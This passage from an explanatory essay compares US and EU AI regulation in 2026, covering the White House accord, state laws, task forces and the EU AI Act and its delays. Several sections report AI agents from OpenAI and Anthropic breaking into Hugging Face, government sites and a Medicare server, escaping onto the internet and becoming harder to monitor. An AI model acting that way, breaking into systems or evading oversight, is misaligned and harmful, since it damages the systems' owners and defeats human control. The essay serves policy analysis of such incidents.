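The plan also included measures against danger. It called for government experts to test whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It also called for federally funded laboratories to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders, which would address the weakness found in the MIT study that Amodei cites. But none of these measures created a legal duty for AI companies.

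Selling abroad also proved hard to combine with beating China. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. The approvals included 225,000 chips for Tencent and Alibaba, both now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. In November 2026 the department tightened the rules on Chinese developers renting restricted chips in foreign data centres, and House leaders of both parties backed further limits.

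### Washington against the states

Most American AI rules come from the states, so the administration has tried to override them. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that an executive order in December 2025 then cut off some broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws and told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. It also reports that in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

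There is a reasonable case for a single national standard, because a start-up can't follow dozens of rulebooks as easily as Google can. States introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to CCIA, a technology trade group. CCIA's claim that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035 is much weaker, because about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that the group assumes faster AI adoption would bring.

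The president can't cancel a state law by himself, as the privacy group EPIC has argued, but pressure can change state policy without a court ruling. While xAI and the Justice Department were suing over Colorado's broad 2024 AI law, the state replaced it with a weaker one based on notices, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a bill requiring the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. The White House called the bill "unfixable", and it died in the state Senate. Fiefia then beat a sitting state senator in a primary with 69.5% of the vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

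### The accord of 29 September

The federal position started to shift in June 2026, when Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release. Over the following months, the public learned that AI agents had broken into Hugging Face and government websites, and Amodei called for a slower pace. Trump refused, saying on 26 September that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" and vowing on 29 September never to "stifle" AI, as the Associated Press and CBS News reported.

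On the 29th he also signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, lists its four commitments:

1. Internal controls should monitor models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and keep them from hacking or getting into systems unintentionally.
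2. A team inside the company should check that these controls work and fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor should assess the controls too.
4. An independent committee of the board should oversee all this and receive the reports.

An outside audit would be an improvement on companies assessing themselves. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord creates no government-appointed auditor and specifies no single method of testing. The four commitments also set no deadline or pass mark, and they don't require companies to publish the results or report break-ins. A failure to report a break-in left Australia uninformed for three months. In the Seoul promises of 2024, companies had at least agreed not to release a model that exceeded their own risk limits.

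Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court or regulator can enforce it, and its text says only that it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, might be able to act if a company misled its customers about keeping the promises, but this is untested. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which carries a legal risk for them because plaintiffs have already sued over their alleged coordination to "pace" AI.

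The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows. The White House said the name captured the technology's "promise" and "potential", which makes the order an unusually literal example of framing. But AI researchers have long used "superintelligence" to mean a system far more capable than people, and the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on developing one. Earlier in September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. In a poll that Crowell & Moring cites, 53% preferred the name "artificial intelligence" and 9% preferred "super intelligence".

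### From self-policing to "the cop on the beat"

On 30 September an official confirmed to Reuters that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies, and Axios reported that the inquiry had been under way for weeks. The inquiry is a more serious constraint than the accord because the FTC can demand documents and take a company to court. Yet in July the FTC had proposed a policy under which federal law would override conflicting state AI laws, and had given Colorado's as an example.

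On 4 October 2026 Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the force will consult consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies. The force has 120 days to report, until about 1 February 2027.

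Clayton soon sounded tougher than the accord. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), he says the task force is considering mandatory incident reports and that Americans want to know the government is watching. As an example, he cites Anthropic agents that filed 20 incomplete visa applications on the State Department's website during tests. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he says. The task force can only recommend mandatory reporting, which Congress would probably have to enact.

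The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. It will prosecute criminals who misuse AI, but it will also take over the earlier effort to challenge state laws and advise on legislation that avoids "burdensome regulation". National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* says the practical effect remains to be seen.

The administration has also begun talking to China about the dangers of AI. After Trump met President Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios. China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November. A channel for warnings falls far short of an agreed limit on frontier models, but both countries have a reason to use it because AI agents run by others could enter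 their networks.

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, and in one exit poll 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes many bills. The FRONTIER Act, the closest of these to a general safety law, would require independent audits and incident reports from companies that train the largest models. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model presented "an imminent catastrophic risk".

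The original bill would have stopped states from adding their own audit, reporting or transparency duties. On 19 November its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, proposed a version that would leave stricter state laws in force. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not endorsed the changes. Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats, and most bills need 60 votes there to reach a final vote. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both houses. A federal law is possible in 2027, but it would need votes from a fair number of Republicans.

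### The rules that already bind

Three states have passed binding laws for the largest developers:

| State law | What the largest developers must do | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety plan, report the most serious incidents within 15 days, and send the state summaries of the risks from models used inside the company | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
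| Illinois, SB 315 | Have an independent auditor check them every year | Audits from 2028 |

California's 2026 laws add a process for validating AI auditors. Illinois will need a similar process, because an unvetted auditor can be independent but incompetent.

California's law covers models that a company uses only internally, which matters because the 2026 break-ins happened before or outside any public release. But its definition of a critical incident is narrow, mostly covering death, injury and threats on the scale of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An agent that reads files on a Medicare server probably wouldn't count. The fines are also small, at up to $1 million per violation in California and, in New York, $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

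### How the European law sorts AI

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, has been in force since August 2024. It regulates most AI by what people use it for:

| Category | Examples | Requirement | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Scoring citizens on their social behaviour; since 2026, making sexual images of people without consent | Nobody may sell or use it | February 2025; new bans December 2026 |
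| High-risk uses | Hiring, credit scoring, exam marking, deciding who gets public benefits | Manage risks, use suitable data, keep records, let people oversee it | 2 December 2027 (originally August 2026) |
| High-risk products | AI in medical devices and lifts | The same, alongside the product's safety checks | 2 August 2028 (originally August 2027) |
| Transparency | Chatbots, deepfakes | Tell people they are dealing with AI | August 2026 |
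| Everything else | Spam filters, video games | Almost nothing | |

The high-risk category is meant to prevent the kind of harm that Telangana's ration-card software caused. A European welfare office using a similar system would have to test it, keep records and have a competent person oversee it.

This scheme leaves a gap for models such as GPT-4o, which have no single use, so legislators added separate duties for "general-purpose" models while negotiating the law. Every developer of such a model must document it, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. The law classes the most capable models as posing "systemic risk", and presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Developers of these models must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious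 incidents to the Commission's AI Office.

These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate a model itself, and restrict or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with €50 billion in turnover could owe €1.5 billion. For prohibited uses, the limit is 7% or €35 million.

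### Why Europe postponed its rules

The EU eased its AI rules before the break-ins became public. The Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, and the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) is dated 8 July, the day OpenAI's agents got out onto the internet. It delayed the duties for high-risk AI systems by 16 months for listed uses and 12 months for products. The changes took effect on 27 July, six days before the first of these duties would have started.

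According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), the official reasons were to simplify the rules, reduce the burden on business and fix acknowledged problems with implementation. The main practical problem was that the technical standards explaining how to comply weren't ready, and some countries hadn't chosen the authorities that would enforce the law. Businesses also applied heavy pressure. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause so that Europe could compete.

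The standards problem was a good reason for some delay. A small company can't prove that its hiring software meets a standard that nobody has written. But critics had good arguments too:

- People whom software refuses a job, a loan or a benefit must wait longer for protection. More than a hundred civil society groups and trade unions opposed the wider package as a rollback of digital rights, and the EU's data protection authorities voiced concern about the delay.
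- High-risk systems already on sale before the new date mostly escape the duties unless their makers change them significantly. A later start therefore exempts more systems, though those meant for public authorities must comply by 2030.
- Companies that had prepared for August 2026 spent money their slower competitors could put off. That makes the next deadline easier to ignore.

The 2030 date matters most for welfare. A welfare office that installs a system in 2027 could run it for nearly three years before the duties apply, and the Dutch tax authority's system caused its harm in about four years.

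National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies not to read the delay as a general retreat. Legislators left the duties for general-purpose models in place and banned AI that makes child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the ban took effect on 2 December, and that the Commission used a separate law that day to question Google, Apple and Meta about "nudification" apps. Europe postponed the protections against everyday harm by officials, banks and employers, but kept those aimed at frontier models and at harms that almost no one defends.

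### One medical assistant under both systems

A company selling American clinics a tool like AI Consult, the assistant in the Nairobi clinics, could make a decent case that the Food and Drug Administration need not review it. A 2016 amendment to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act excludes some software from medical device regulation. The software must work from medical information without analysing images or signals, advise a health professional, and let that person review the basis for each recommendation instead of relying on it. AI Consult reads typed notes, advises a clinical officer and gives a reason. Kenya's regulator similarly decided that the tool was outside its remit.

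The last condition is the weak point. The reason a language model gives for its advice may not be what produced it, and the health workers in the Nigerian study struggled to tell good advice from bad. A law that relies on professionals to catch mistakes therefore protects patients less than it seems to.

In the EU, software that informs diagnosis or treatment generally needs a certificate from an independent body under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017. The maker has to provide clinical evidence that the software is safe and works as claimed. An AI tool that needs this certificate also counts as high-risk under the AI Act. From August 2028, its maker will therefore have to use data suited to the place where clinics use it, log what it does, and help clinicians avoid trusting it too readily. OpenAI would have to give the maker technical information about the underlying model. The medical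 device rules already apply, so the postponement wouldn't leave patients without any safeguard.

The European approach would have required someone to check for the kind of mismatch that spoiled the British COVID-19 model in Viet Nam. But certification would probably cost several times Penda's model fees, which would be only about $16,000 a year. The Nairobi trial established neither a benefit nor a harm, so it doesn't clearly favour either approach. However, the tool's dependence on coaching suggests that checks after installation matter at least as much as checks before.

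### One frontier model under both systems

The positions are further apart for a company about to release a more capable successor to the models that attacked Hugging Face:

| | US federal government | US states | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tests before release | Voluntary | Published safety plans | Required |
| Outside checks | Promised in the accord | Illinois audits from 2028 | Expected for the most capable models |
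| Reporting incidents | No general duty | Severe incidents only | Serious incidents, to the AI Office |
| Power to block a model | None written for AI | Mainly fines | Commission can restrict or withdraw it |
| Largest fine | None | $1–3 million per violation | 3% of turnover or €15 million |

The EU's rules are the strictest of those compared here, but they are largely untested. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. On 6 November the office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told reporters that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission had learned of some from the press and still lacked an overall picture. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI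 e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she added that the companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

Both companies had replied by 24 November. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, citing unnamed people, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the replies.

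Constantin (2026) notes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that it is disputed whether the AI Act covers the break-ins. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. OpenAI never meant to release the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face damage, so it has a serious argument that the exemption applies. But Article 55 requires developers of systemic-risk models to address risks from "development" as well as from sale and use, and the exemption makes most sense for research that stays in the laboratory. The Commission could not enforce these duties until three weeks after the attack, which may give the companies another defence.

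If the companies won that argument, Europe's strictest rules would apply only after the stage at which the worst incidents of 2026 occurred. If they lost, they would be investigated, and Trump would probably describe the investigation as an attack on American business, as he has often described European technology law.

Enforcement also requires knowing whether what companies report is true. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter in which research groups and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, among others, point out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to check claims about computing power and test results, and to be ready to remove models from the market. The Commission is also asking about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

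These laws do little for other countries. Developers report to California, New York or Brussels, and no provision requires them to warn a ministry in Nairobi if their agent enters its server. A voluntary code that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2025 gives them five days to tell the EU's AI Office about a serious cybersecurity breach involving their models. After OpenAI recorded such a breach at Medicare, Australia, which isn't in the EU, waited 29 days to be told.
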